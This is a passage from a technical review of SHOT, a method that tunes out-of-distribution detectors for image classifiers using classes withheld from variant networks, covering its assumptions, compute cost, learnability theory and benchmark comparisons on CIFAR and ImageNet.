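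They report that each experiment took roughly 30 minutes on a workstation and call the computing requirements manageable with graphics cards such as the Nvidia RTX 3090. They do not define "experiment". If it means training one variant, the CIFAR-10 study took about 25 hours and the CIFAR-100 study about 40, which is plausible for a ResNet-18 on tiny images. The 30-minute figure can hardly apply to training a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet-1K. Even with 300 classes withheld, more than 800,000 images remain, and 90 passes through them in half an hour would require processing over 40,000 images a second. A developer can get a better estimate by timing one training run of the full network and multiplying by the figure in the last column of the table.

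Much of the computation comes from trying several values of $M$. With $M$ fixed at 2, ten draws on CIFAR-10 take about as much compute as eight full trainings instead of 35. The variants can also train in parallel, since none depends on another. This computation happens before deployment, and the finished detector runs no slower than one tuned any other way. However, a new architecture or a substantially different set of classes requires new variants.

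Mondal and Sundaramoorthi acknowledge that the extra training is not negligible but argue that it is often more convenient and reliable than collecting OOD data, which may take considerable engineering and repeated trial and error. Their own case supports this, because they needed six variants of a small network, while recording signals from representative unknown transmitters is impractical. The argument is weaker when training takes a lot of compute and some plausible OOD data is easy to find.

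Mondal and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and they warn that transformers generally require more compute. They also name segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, and large language models as cases where training the variants could take a lot of compute. A developer with the resources to train a model only once cannot train even one variant from scratch.

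## Why withheld classes may lie near the training data, and what that assumes

Tuning on withheld classes makes sense only if deer and ships can stand in for inputs that nobody has collected. Mondal and colleagues argue that they can, because the deer photographs in CIFAR-10 went through the same collection process as the cats and trucks and so differ from them in little but class. Deer should therefore be the hardest kind of OOD input for a variant network that never trained on them. A detector that can separate deer from cats and trucks should then also catch stranger inputs, such as house numbers.

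Mondal and colleagues call this a conjecture, and they also conjecture that tuning on withheld classes recovers the true boundary between ID and OOD data. The argument relies on four assumptions:

- Future unknowns resemble the known classes as a population.
- The withheld classes are absent from the remaining images, including their backgrounds.
- The variant networks and the full network have similar features.
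- Success on near-OOD carries over to far-OOD.

None of these holds automatically, but a developer can check each of them to some extent.

### Why examples near the boundary might be enough

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi explain the idea with a picture in which a large ellipse represents the ID data and OOD data may lie anywhere outside it. A collected OOD sample, such as OpenOOD's tuning images, occupies a small patch on one side of the ellipse. Tuning on that patch puts a boundary between it and the ellipse, which works if future unknowns fall on the same side but may fail if they don't. Each draw of withheld classes supplies a different patch close to the ID data, and so traces a different part of the boundary. With enough draws, these parts may join up around the whole ellipse.

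The hope that boundary examples are enough is older than SHOT. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) describes a generator that produces artificial OOD examples at the low-density edge of the ID data. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (2018) gives the intuition that a classifier that learns to be uncertain at the edge will also be uncertain about everything beyond it.

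*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) tested such a generator on two-dimensional data, where the result is easy to see. Even after much adjustment, the generator produced points along only part of the edge. The paper also notes that the original demonstration used a classifier already trained on OOD points near the ID data, which probably guided where the generator placed its points.

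Withheld classes are real photographs, so using them avoids the difficulty of generating realistic examples. Coverage remains a problem, because ten classes of animals and vehicles can locate the boundary only in the directions where animals and vehicles lie.

The claim that withheld classes are near-OOD has better support. The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines near-OOD data as having only a semantic shift, while far-OOD data also has an obvious covariate shift. Classes withheld from a single dataset meet the near-OOD definition almost by construction. Zhang and colleagues agree that such splits are suitable for studying near-OOD detection, but they prefer to build benchmarks from separate datasets because splitting leaves fewer classes on each side.

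However, this definition depends on where the pictures come from, not where they lie in feature space. A ship withheld from a set of mostly animals could be easy to detect. A developer can check this by computing the AUROC of the plain energy score on each withheld class and on a public far-OOD set such as Textures. If AUROC is no lower on the withheld classes, they aren't hard examples for this network.

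### Whether future unknowns resemble the known classes

The argument depends on the assumption that known classes and future unknowns are drawn from the same larger population of classes. This is plausible for a wildlife camera trained on forty species if most of the unfamiliar things it records will be other animals, but less so if most will be objects such as rucksacks and car headlights.

*Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet*, by Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, provides a useful model for a check. It divides ImageNet classes into known classes, negative classes that a network learns to reject, and unknown classes that appear only in testing. In one of its three splits, the known classes are 30 kinds of hunting dog, the negative classes are 31 other kinds, and the unknown classes are 55 other four-legged animals. Across the splits, the methods worked well on the negative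 classes but did worse on the unknown ones.

Those networks trained on the negative classes, and a network with millions of weights can fit those classes far more closely than a detector with one to seven parameters. The drop should therefore be smaller when a developer only tunes a detector. But it could still occur, again because one family of classes is a poor guide to another.

A developer can test this on CIFAR-10 by training a variant without deer, horse, ship and truck, tuning the detector on deer and horse, and measuring its AUROC on ship and truck. The developer can then tune the detector on some ship and truck images instead and measure its AUROC on others. A large gap between the two results means that the best parameters depend on the family of classes, so future unknowns from a new family may need different ones.

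Real unknowns are better still, if the developer has any. With even thirty pictures from a fault log, the developer can check whether the detector gives real unknowns scores like those of the withheld classes. The developer should keep these pictures for this test and not tune on them, since thirty pictures of three or four things would make a poor tuning set.

### Why classes are the unit of evidence

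If future unknowns are new classes, a developer learns about them mainly from the number of withheld classes and only slightly from the number of images. Suppose that a detector's AUROC varies from class to class with a standard deviation of 0.08. With ten withheld classes, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{0.08}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.025$$

The standard error cannot fall below about 0.025, however many images each class has. If 100 images per class add sampling noise of 0.03 to each class's AUROC, the standard error is 0.027, and using 10,000 images per class lowers it only to 0.025. To halve it, the developer would need forty classes.

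A confidence interval calculated by resampling images will be far too narrow for performance on new classes. The developer should calculate AUROC separately for each withheld class and resample the classes instead.

Repeating the draws does not remove this limit, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. Ten draws of two classes each make twenty selections, so some classes must repeat. More draws make the estimate for these ten classes more precise, but they cannot add classes from outside the dataset.

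Related withheld classes also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. Palechor and colleagues list 116 dog classes among ImageNet's 1,000. A random draw of 50 classes contains about six of them on average, and the variant still trains on the other 110 or so. Good results on the six withheld breeds are therefore closer to a single piece of evidence about dogs than to six separate pieces of evidence about unknown classes.

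Choosing between two settings takes less evidence than predicting performance. A class that is hard at one ReAct ceiling is usually hard at another, so much of the variation cancels when the developer compares the ceilings class by class. If the difference in AUROC between two ceilings has a standard deviation of 0.02 across ten classes, the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.006. Ten classes may therefore be enough to pick the better ceiling but still far too few to be confident of an AUROC of 0.86 on new classes.

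This problem is worst for tasks with few classes. With the same spread of 0.08, the standard error for four classes is 0.04 even if the developer withholds each in turn. The variants also become less like the full network. Withholding one of three classes leaves a network whose features only have to separate two classes, while withholding one of two leaves nothing to classify.

### Withheld classes that remain in the pictures

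Automobiles may remain in the training data after every image labelled "automobile" is removed, because a photograph can show several things while its label names only one. A parked car may appear behind a truck, for example. The variant then trains on automobiles under the wrong label, and the withheld automobiles may resemble its training data more than a truly new class would. Tuning on them fits the detector to a different task from the one it will perform in use.

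This kind of overlap also occurs between separate datasets. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from TinyImageNet because they overlapped with CIFAR, and another 1,305 from Places365.

The full network can help with the check because it was trained on the withheld class. The developer runs it on reserved images of the remaining classes and looks at those to which it assigns, say, at least a 10% probability of showing an automobile. This will find cars in the foreground better than small ones in the distance, so a random sample is worth checking too. If none of 200 randomly chosen images contains an automobile, the true share of images that do is probably below 1.5%.

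If the overlap is substantial, the developer can delete the affected images from the variant's training set or withhold the overlapping classes together.

### Known classes under changed conditions

Withheld classes simulate semantic shift but not covariate shift. The withheld deer photographs cover the same range of cameras, weather and framing as the other photographs, so tuning on them provides no evidence about how the detector handles a known class in unfamiliar conditions.

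A developer may count a picture of an automobile in a snowstorm as ID or OOD. Either way, tuning never penalises parameters that make the detector get it wrong.

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi write that SHOT generally performed best on vision benchmarks for both semantic and covariate shifts. The far-OOD test sets combine new classes with a new style, but none contains known classes under changed conditions, so the results do not extend to cases like the snowy automobile.

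Zhang and colleagues provide suitable test data for ImageNet, including 10,000 images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, sets with altered styles, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. All the methods they examined had significant difficulty when these images were counted as ID. On other tasks, a developer can blur or darken the reserved ID images and count how many the detector flags. A detector that accepts 95% of clean images but only 70% of slightly blurred ones may be unsuitable for an outdoor camera, even if its AUROC on withheld classes is high.

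Withholding classes can introduce covariate shift, depending on how the classes are defined. In the radio study by Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, the six classes came from three transmitters, each recorded on two days. Twelve of the fifteen possible draws of two classes withhold one day from each of two transmitters, so the variant still trains on both transmitters' signals from the other day. These draws simulate known transmitters on an unfamiliar day. Only three draws remove a transmitter completely, so at least three of the study's six draws must have left every transmitter in the training data.

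These draws are legitimate under Mondal and Sundaramoorthi's convention, in which covariate shift can count as OOD. But the final test used a transmitter that was entirely absent from training, so at least half of the draws simulated a different kind of change from the one in the test.

### Whether the variants' features resemble the full network's

Separately trained networks order their features differently. The 37th feature might respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another. This does not harm ReAct, VRA or PLF, because each applies the same function to every feature. They need the overall distribution of feature values to be similar across the networks, which Mondal and colleagues expect if the developer withholds only a small share of the classes.

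Percentiles adjust for differences in this distribution's scale but not its shape. To check the shape, the developer can run the same reserved images of the remaining classes through a variant and the full network, and compare ratios of percentiles. In the ImageNet figures of Sun and colleagues, the 95th percentile is 1.5 times the 90th. If a variant's ratio were 2.5, its large features would be much more extreme, and the best percentile for a ceiling could easily be different.

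A more direct check uses any public dataset that is OOD for both networks. The developer tries about twenty parameter settings on each network and compares how the settings rank. If the best settings on the variant are also among the best on the full network, the parameters transfer well, at least for that dataset. The dataset does not have to represent future unknowns, because the check only tests whether the two networks respond alike.

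### Near and far in one dimension

Suppose a detector uses a single measurement $x$. All ID inputs lie between 0 and 1, the withheld classes lie between 1.5 and 2, and a far-OOD input lies at 10.

The simplest detector flags every input above a cut-off. Any cut-off between 1 and 1.5 separates the tuning data perfectly and also flags the input at 10. Success on near examples carries over to far ones here because an input can only become more suspicious as $x$ increases.

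Now give the score some flexibility:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x < 2 \\ 2 + m(x-2) & \text{if } x \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

All the tuning data lies at or below 2, where the slope $m$ has no effect, so AUROC is 100% for every value of $m$. At $x = 10$, however, the score is $2 + 8m$. A slope of 1 gives a score of 10, but a slope of −1 gives −6, which makes the input look more familiar than any ID input. If the threshold is 1.2, the detector misses this far input whenever $m$ is below −0.1. A search that picked $m$ uniformly at random between −5 and 5 would therefore miss it 49% of the time.

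PLF has a similar freedom in its last slope, $m_2$. Some ID features lie above the second breakpoint, so the tuning data constrains the slope. But if a far-OOD input produces a spike well beyond anything in the tuning set, PLF extends the line to that value, whereas ReAct and VRA hold the output constant above their ceilings. Fixing $m_2$ at zero would make PLF do the same, but would leave it with one fewer parameter.

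Even the simple cut-off fails if the far input lies at −10, because all the near examples were on the other side. A theoretical result in *ATOM* (2020) assumes a condition that rules this out. The detector there accepts inputs within some distance of a centre, and the example outliers lie on a larger sphere around the ID data. A few ID examples are then enough to find a good centre, provided the outliers cover every part of the sphere with at least some minimum density. Withheld classes may not meet this condition, because they may all lie in a few directions from the ID data.

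It is also risky to assume that a picture's features are far from the ID data just because it looks far-OOD to a person. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, the plain energy score had an AUROC of 80.91% on near-OOD and 79.77% on far-OOD, so the house numbers and textures were no easier than the other objects. On ImageNet-200, RankFeat, another detector that modifies a network's features, had an AUROC of 56.92% on near-OOD, slightly better than chance, and 38.22% on far-OOD, clearly worse than chance.

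However, Zhang and colleagues found that improvements on near-OOD and far-OOD went together across methods on ImageNet-1K. A detector that is good at one is therefore more likely to be good at the other, but the best parameters for near-OOD may not be the best for far-OOD.

To check this, a developer can tune on near-OOD data and test on far-OOD data. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses such a protocol for methods that train on example outliers, taking the outliers from the near-OOD group when the test data is far-OOD and from the far-OOD group when it is near-OOD. With SHOT, a developer can keep a few public far-OOD datasets for testing only. These should include pure noise, since networks trained on withheld classes have failed on it.

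### When OOD detection is possible without OOD data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined when a method trained only on ID data can learn to detect OOD data. They call the problem learnable if, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration, the method's expected error approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows. The problem is not learnable when all possible pairs are considered.

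The main obstacle is overlap. Fang and colleagues show that learning requires

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of OOD inputs, $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are a detector's error rates on ID and OOD inputs, and $R^{\alpha}$ is its overall error rate. The symbol $\inf_h$ means the lowest value that any available detector can reach.

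Ignoring mistakes in class labels, a detector that accepts everything makes no errors on ID inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on OOD inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But if ID and OOD inputs overlap, no single detector avoids both kinds of error, so the left-hand side is above zero. The best compromise depends on $\alpha$, and ID data gives no information about $\alpha$.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. AUROC does not depend on $\alpha$, the unknown share of OOD inputs, so that share cannot be the only obstacle.

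Keeping the two distributions apart is not enough either. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove this for any type of detector in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. However large the ID sample, infinitely many pairs of distributions are consistent with it, and a detector that allows for all of them has to reject much of the ID data. For any method, the expected error on some pair is at least about $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, or 25% if half of the inputs are OOD.

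Their proof uses a very simple family of detectors, each of which accepts all but one of the numbers from 0 to 1. This disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that the problem is learnable whenever the family is simple enough and contains a perfect detector.

The positive results all add an assumption about where OOD data can lie. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the OOD images clearly differ from the ID images in both class and style, as far-OOD images do. Garov and Chaudhuri's method works if a gap of more than $\tau$ separates ID from OOD data. It draws a ball of radius $\tau$ around every training example and accepts any input that falls inside a ball. Because of the gap, no OOD input can fall inside one, and with enough examples the balls cover nearly all the ID data.

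KNN with $k = 1$ is very similar, with the threshold as the radius. Such a detector can safely be tuned on near OOD inputs, because a radius small enough to exclude the nearest ones also excludes any that are further from the training data.

For near-OOD data, where no such gap exists, Garov and Chaudhuri assume instead that one of the two densities is Hölder continuous, which means it cannot change too sharply over a short distance. If the OOD density has this property and is zero wherever ID data occurs, little OOD data can lie close to an ID example, so small balls again work.

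Both methods need to be given either the gap or the constants that limit how sharply the density changes. SHOT can be seen as an attempt to estimate such a number from withheld classes. The theorems do not cover that estimate. If a future unknown lies closer to the ID data than any withheld class did, the estimated gap is too large and the guarantee no longer applies.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) comes closer to the situation of a developer with example outliers, because it gives an upper bound on a detector's error when training includes such examples. The part of the bound that reflects the difference between the examples and real OOD data remains constant and non-negligible. The proof also assumes that the examples are a subset of the OOD data that the detector will meet. Withheld deer do not meet this assumption, because they are ID for the full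 network.

### The comparison with OpenOOD's tuning images

Mondal and colleagues compared detectors tuned on withheld classes with the same detectors tuned on OpenOOD's subsets of OOD images. They used a ResNet-18 for ImageNet-200 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. The figures below are average AUROCs in per cent, with the result of OpenOOD tuning before the arrow and the result of tuning on withheld classes after it.

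| Detector | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 81.87 → 82.50 | 92.31 → 90.89 | 77.38 → 77.44 | 93.67 → 92.64 |
| ASH | 82.38 → 81.95 | 93.90 → 92.69 | 78.17 → 78.22 | 95.74 → 95.26 |
| KNN | 81.57 → 81.59 | 93.16 → 91.49 | 71.10 → 71.48 | 90.18 → 89.93 |
| VRA | 82.22 → 82.32 | 93.53 → 92.56 | 77.75 → 75.29 | 94.89 → 91.85 |
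| PLF | 82.23 → 82.69 | 93.23 → 89.96 | 76.82 → 78.08 | 95.27 → 91.90 |

On both benchmarks, all five detectors did worse on far-OOD when tuned on withheld classes, while four of the five did slightly better on near-OOD. The exceptions were ASH on ImageNet-200 and VRA on ImageNet-1K. Many of the near-OOD gains are tiny, and the ImageNet-1K figures come from a single trained network, so a gain of 0.05 points there is not evidence of improvement. The far-OOD losses are larger and more consistent, but the five detectors share networks and test images, so their results are not independent.

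Mondal and colleagues describe the two ways of tuning as generally comparable. This is fair for ASH and KNN on ImageNet-1K but overstates the similarity for PLF. PLF's far-OOD AUROC fell from 95.27% to 91.90%, which means the share of ID–OOD pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 4.73% to 8.10%.

On ImageNet, the comparison favours OpenOOD's tuning because its tuning images come from OpenImage-O, as does one of the three far-OOD test sets. This advantage, rather than a weakness of withheld classes, may therefore explain part of the loss on far-OOD.

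OpenImage-O alone cannot explain PLF's whole loss on ImageNet-1K. With withheld classes, PLF had AUROCs of 94.43% on iNaturalist, 90.28% on Textures and 90.98% on OpenImage-O. If the entire difference came from OpenImage-O, the detector tuned by OpenOOD would need an AUROC of about 101% there to reach its average of 95.27%. PLF must also have scored lower with withheld classes on iNaturalist, Textures or both.

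The size of the losses roughly fits the one-dimensional example. PLF, with seven parameters, lost more than three points on far-OOD on both benchmarks, while no one-parameter detector lost more than 1.7. VRA lost 3.04 points on ImageNet-1K but 0.97 on ImageNet-200, so the number of parameters is at best part of the explanation.

The CIFAR results, all with a ResNet-18, are more mixed:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
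|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 87.11 → 87.53 | 90.42 → 90.97 | 80.77 → 80.52 | 80.39 → 80.76 |
| ASH | 75.27 → 77.99 | 78.49 → 80.71 | 78.20 → 78.39 | 80.58 → 79.33 |
| KNN | 90.64 → 90.50 | 92.96 → 92.77 | 80.18 → 79.91 | 82.40 → 82.44 |
| VRA | 88.91 → 87.40 | 92.08 → 91.57 | 80.63 → 80.06 | 81.39 → 81.12 |
| PLF | 89.74 → 86.75 | 92.66 → 90.63 | 80.82 → 80.93 | 80.69 → 80.43 |

On CIFAR-10, ReAct and ASH did better on both groups when tuned on withheld classes, and the other three did worse on both. ASH's gains of 2.72 and 2.22 points are smaller than the standard deviations of its new results, 2.90 and 4.38, so they may be noise. PLF's loss of 2.99 points on near-OOD is several times its standard deviation and is probably real.

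For CIFAR the shared source is TinyImageNet, a near-OOD test set, so any advantage should appear on near-OOD instead. On CIFAR-10, VRA and PLF did lose more on near-OOD than on far-OOD. On CIFAR-100, most of the changes are too small to tell whether the same is true.

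## Choosing how many classes to withhold, and which

A CIFAR-10 variant with one class withheld still trains on the other nine, so it should closely resemble the full network. But its tuning set contains only one kind of unknown. If that class is deer, the search may settle on parameters that flag deer and miss ships. Withholding five classes puts five kinds of unknown in the tuning set, but the variant then trains on half the images and learns to distinguish only five classes, so its features may differ more from the full network's. Mondal and colleagues describe this trade-off and offer a rule for choosing $M$, the number of withheld classes.

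### Many small draws or a few large ones

Repeating the draws softens the trade-off, because many small draws can cover as many classes as a few large ones. If a developer draws $M$ of $n$ classes at random, $N$ times over, the expected number of classes withheld at least once is

$$n\left[1-\left(1-\frac{M}{n}\right)^N\right]$$

For the draws that Mondal and colleagues made, this gives:

| ID data | Draws for each $M$ | Classes covered with the smallest $M$ | Classes covered with the largest $M$ |
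|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6.5 of 10 ($M$ = 1) | 10 of 10 ($M$ = 5) |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 40 of 100 ($M$ = 5) | 99 of 100 ($M$ = 40) |
| ImageNet-200 | 3 | 29 of 200 ($M$ = 10) | 98 of 200 ($M$ = 40) |
| ImageNet-1K | 5 | 226 of 1,000 ($M$ = 50) | 832 of 1,000 ($M$ = 300) |

With $M = 10$ on ImageNet-200, only about one class in seven ever plays the unknown.

Instead of drawing classes independently, a developer can withhold every class exactly once by shuffling the classes, splitting them into groups of $M$, and training one variant without each group. Each of the $n/M$ variants uses $1 - M/n$ of the compute of a full training, so the total is $n/M - 1$ full trainings. The main reason to choose a large $M$ is therefore to save compute. CIFAR-10 requires the equivalent of four full trainings with $M = 2$ and nine with $M = 1$, while ImageNet-200 requires four with $M = 40$ and 19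 with $M = 10$.

$M$ also affects how closely the withheld classes resemble the remaining ones. Withheld trucks are hard to detect if automobiles are still in the training data, and probably easier if automobiles are withheld too. When a random draw includes truck, the chance that it also includes automobile is $(M-1)/(n-1)$. On CIFAR-10, this is 11% with $M = 2$ and 44% with $M = 5$.

### The rule for choosing M

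Mondal and colleagues tune the detector separately for each value of $M$. They then sample new tuning sets from the same variants, score the tuned parameters on them, and keep the $M$ with the best average score. Resampling stops the rule from favouring parameters that happened to fit particular images. It does not test the parameters on new classes, because the variants and their withheld classes stay the same.

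The more serious weakness is that the test changes with $M$. A high score with $M = 5$ may mean that the parameters are good, or only that telling five remaining classes from five withheld ones is easier than telling nine from one.

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, measured how much the number of ID classes can affect OOD detection. They trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet's classes and used the highest softmax probability as the score. Average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000. The effect should be smaller within the ImageNet-1K grid, where the variants keep between 700 and 950 classes. A variant that trains on fewer images may also have poorer features, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody can predict which effect will be larger, so the raw scores for different values of $M$ are not comparable.

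Suppose a developer also scores the plain energy detector, which has no parameters to tune, and gets these invented AUROC values:

| $M$ | Plain energy | Tuned detector | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

The rule selects $M = 5$ because its score of 0.88 is higher. But plain energy, which involves no tuning, also improves by 0.09 from $M = 1$ to $M = 5$, so most of the tuned detector's improvement comes from an easier task. Tuning itself helped more with $M = 1$.

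Comparing gains is better than comparing raw scores, but it has the opposite bias, favoring harder tasks because they leave more room for improvement. A cleaner method is to keep a few variants out of tuning and score every candidate on them, so that candidates tuned with $M = 1$ and $M = 5$ are compared on the same test. Neither method is backed by published results.

### How much M matters on ImageNet

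Mondal and colleagues report test results for every $M$ on ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. They do not list the values their rule selected, but matching the main results to rows of these ablations identifies them. Each cell below gives the selected $M$ and its average AUROC over the five OOD test sets, followed by the range across all values of $M$.

| Detector | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1K, MobileNet-v2 |
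|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10: 87.54 (87.51–87.54) | 150: 86.56 (86.14–86.66) | 200: 81.52 (81.16–81.61) |
| ASH | 10: 88.39 (88.39–89.26) | 250: 88.45 (88.45–88.61) | 200: 82.68 (82.27–84.68) |
| KNN | 10 or 20: 87.52 (87.52–88.44) | 150 to 300: 82.55 (82.43–82.55) | 300: 71.33 (71.03–71.38) |
| VRA | 40: 88.46 (87.94–88.46) | 150: 85.23 (85.22–85.76) | 200: 81.05 (79.81–81.34) |
| PLF | 10: 87.05 (87.05–87.97) | 150: 86.37 (85.09–87.27) | 300: 80.82 (78.77–81.12) |

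Where KNN has several values, their rows are identical.

The ranges correct some apparent misprints. In the ReAct row for 30 classes on ImageNet-200, the SSB-hard score is 85.17, while every other ReAct row has 79.83. The five entries in that row match, in order, the other rows' NINCO score, near-OOD average, Textures score, OpenImage-O score and far-OOD average. The printed average of 87.71 therefore averages the wrong numbers, and the correct figure is almost certainly 87.51. On MobileNet-v2, the ReAct and ASH rows for 300 classes look swapped.

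Another misprint affects the SSB-hard scores for ReAct on the ResNet-50. The six scores, for 50 to 300 withheld classes, repeat, in order, the first six SSB-hard scores in the main results, which are for two detectors and three tuning methods. The printed averages do not match these scores but would match scores between about 73.0 and 73.2, so the averages are probably correct.

Most of the ranges are less than one point, and Mondal and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the choice of $M$. This is mostly right for detectors with one parameter. The largest exception is ASH on MobileNet-v2, which scored 84.68 with 50 withheld classes and less than 83 with every other value of $M$. Nearly all of that difference comes from the near-OOD sets. On SSB-hard, for example, the score was 66.99, compared with about 61 in the other rows, so this result may be another error.

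PLF is less stable. On the ResNet-50, its average falls from 87.27 with 50 classes withheld to 85.09 with 200. Most of the drop is on far-OOD data, where the average falls from 93.28 to 90.06, while the near-OOD average falls only from 78.27 to 77.64. Withholding 50 classes instead of the 150 that the rule selected would have recovered about two-fifths of the far-OOD performance that PLF loses compared with tuning on OpenOOD's images.

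These results don't establish 50 as the right number for PLF. On MobileNet-v2, 50 was the worst value, with 78.77, and 100 was the best, with 81.12. On the ResNet-50, 250 classes did better than 200 or 300, so the trend isn't smooth. Each ImageNet-1K figure comes from one full network and one search over seven parameters, so some of the variation attributed to $M$ may come from the search. The PLF rows for 200 and 300 classes are also identical on all five test sets. This could be a copying error, or the two searches may have started from the same random candidates and kept the same one.

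### Whether the rule picks well

For PLF on ImageNet-200, the rule selected $M = 10$, which had the lowest test average of the four values. For VRA, it selected $M = 40$, which had the highest. It selected the value with the lowest average in four of the table's fifteen combinations.

A fair baseline for the rule is choosing $M$ at random from the same grid, which would give the mean of each detector's row averages. With the misprints corrected, the rule beat this baseline by an average of 0.24 points on MobileNet-v2 and 0.02 on the ResNet-50, and fell short by 0.26 on ImageNet-200. Over all fifteen combinations, the average difference is less than 0.01 points. The combinations share networks and test images, so this is not strong proof that the rule is useless, but the published results give no reason to do the extra work it requires.

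Chance in which classes were drawn may explain some of the choices of $M$. Tuning selected $M = 10$ for four of the five detectors on ImageNet-200, where three draws give only 30 selections. If AUROC varies between classes with a standard deviation of 8 points, an average over 30 classes has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A slightly easy set of classes could therefore make $M = 10$ score best for several detectors at once, even though the differences on the test sets are under one point.

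### The advice to withhold 30 to 40%

In their study of radio transmitters, Mondal and Sundaramoorthi withhold two of six classes, about 33%. They say this is consistent with a finding in the February 2026 paper that withholding 30 to 40% of the classes works well, but that paper does not state such a finding. Its experiments go up to 20% on ImageNet-200 and 30% on ImageNet-1K, and the values the rule selected on these datasets range from 5% to 30%. The CIFAR experiments go to 40% and beyond, but the paper omits their ablations for brevity, saying only that the observations were similar.

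The advice may come from those unpublished results, so it isn't necessarily wrong. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi add that the automatic rule also selects two classes on their data. However, their data has only six classes, so there are few alternatives, and they do not report how those scored. Citing "30 to 40%" as an established result means relying on one sentence in a later paper.

### Random splits and semantic splits

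A developer who knows how the classes are related could choose them by meaning instead of at random, and an older experiment tested this.

Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, divided the CIFAR-100 classes into five parts and trained five networks, each using a different part as OOD data. They tried a random division and a semantic one, in which they grouped classes with similar meanings and spread each group across the five parts, so that a withheld class would normally have close relatives in training. On iSUN, a set of scene photographs, the random division gave an FPR95 of 22.95% and an AUROC of 95.69%, compared with 40.16% and 91.57% for the semantic division.

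The size of this gap is surprising, because the two kinds of split aren't very different. CIFAR-100 has 20 official groups of five classes. If Vyas and colleagues used groups like these, each class withheld in a semantic part had the other four classes in its group in training. In a random part, an average of 3.2 of those four would still have been in training.

Part of the gap may be due to chance. Over five random partitions, FPR95 on one version of TinyImageNet averaged 26.58% with a standard deviation of 4.16 points, while the partition in the main results reached 20.52%. The iSUN comparison probably used that same partition, which would make random selection look better than it usually is. But the 17-point gap is about four times the standard deviation across random partitions, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it, although Vyas and colleagues report only one semantic split.

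The variety of the withheld examples may explain this result. Splits that always leave relatives of the withheld classes in training supply only near-OOD examples, whereas random splits sometimes remove most of a group and so supply more distant examples too. These may have helped with scene photographs, which are far from CIFAR-100's classes. But these networks learned their weights from the withheld classes, and the type of split may matter much less for a detector with only a few parameters. The experiment is a reason to be wary of withholding only classes with close relatives in training, but it is weak evidence about how large the effect would be in tuning.

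### Withholding one sibling or a whole group

The detector has to notice a new member of a familiar group when truck is withheld and automobile, ship and airplane remain, but a new group when all four are withheld. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (2022) uses this difference to set the difficulty of its tests. It removes whole branches of WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree, from ImageNet. Removing a large branch makes the task easy because the withheld classes are very unlike the rest, and removing a small one makes it hard. *Establishing baselines and introducing TernaryMixOE for fine-grained out-of-distribution detection* (2023) does the same with satellite pictures of ships, withholding all civilian ships at one level and a few military types at a finer one.

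*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) reports results that show the size of the difference on the ImageNet splits of Palechor and colleagues. One network was trained on 30 breeds of hunting dog. With the highest logit as the score, its AUROC was 73.15% against 31 other hunting breeds and 85.17% against other four-legged animals. Another network, trained on all the dog classes, had 85.96% against other four-legged animals and 96.93% against non-animals. Neither network had trained on any of the unfamiliar classes, so the gaps of 11 to 12 points reflect how closely those classes resemble the known ones.

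The same experiments suggest that a detector tuned on siblings alone may do less well on other unknown classes. Bisgin and colleagues tuned three more elaborate detectors, OpenMax, EVM and PROSER, on the sibling breeds. Their measure adds up the share of known images that a detector accepts and labels correctly when it wrongly accepts 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of unknown ones. On new pictures of the sibling breeds, the three scored 1.16, 1.17 and 1.25, compared with 1.17 for the highest logit, which needs no tuning. On the other animals they scored 1.36, 1.34 and 1.44, compared with 1.51 for the highest logit. All three therefore fell behind the untuned score on the new group, although none trailed it by more than 0.01 on the siblings. They differ from the highest logit in more than their tuning, so tuning on siblings may not be the cause, but a developer should check for this pattern.

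The best parameters also changed from split to split. For the plain networks, the best number of extra outputs for PROSER was 100, 1 and 10 on the three splits. Bisgin and colleagues found no clear trend and concluded that every new dataset or application needs its own tuning. The known classes also differ between the splits, so the choice of withheld classes is only one possible cause.

### Splits that follow the class hierarchy

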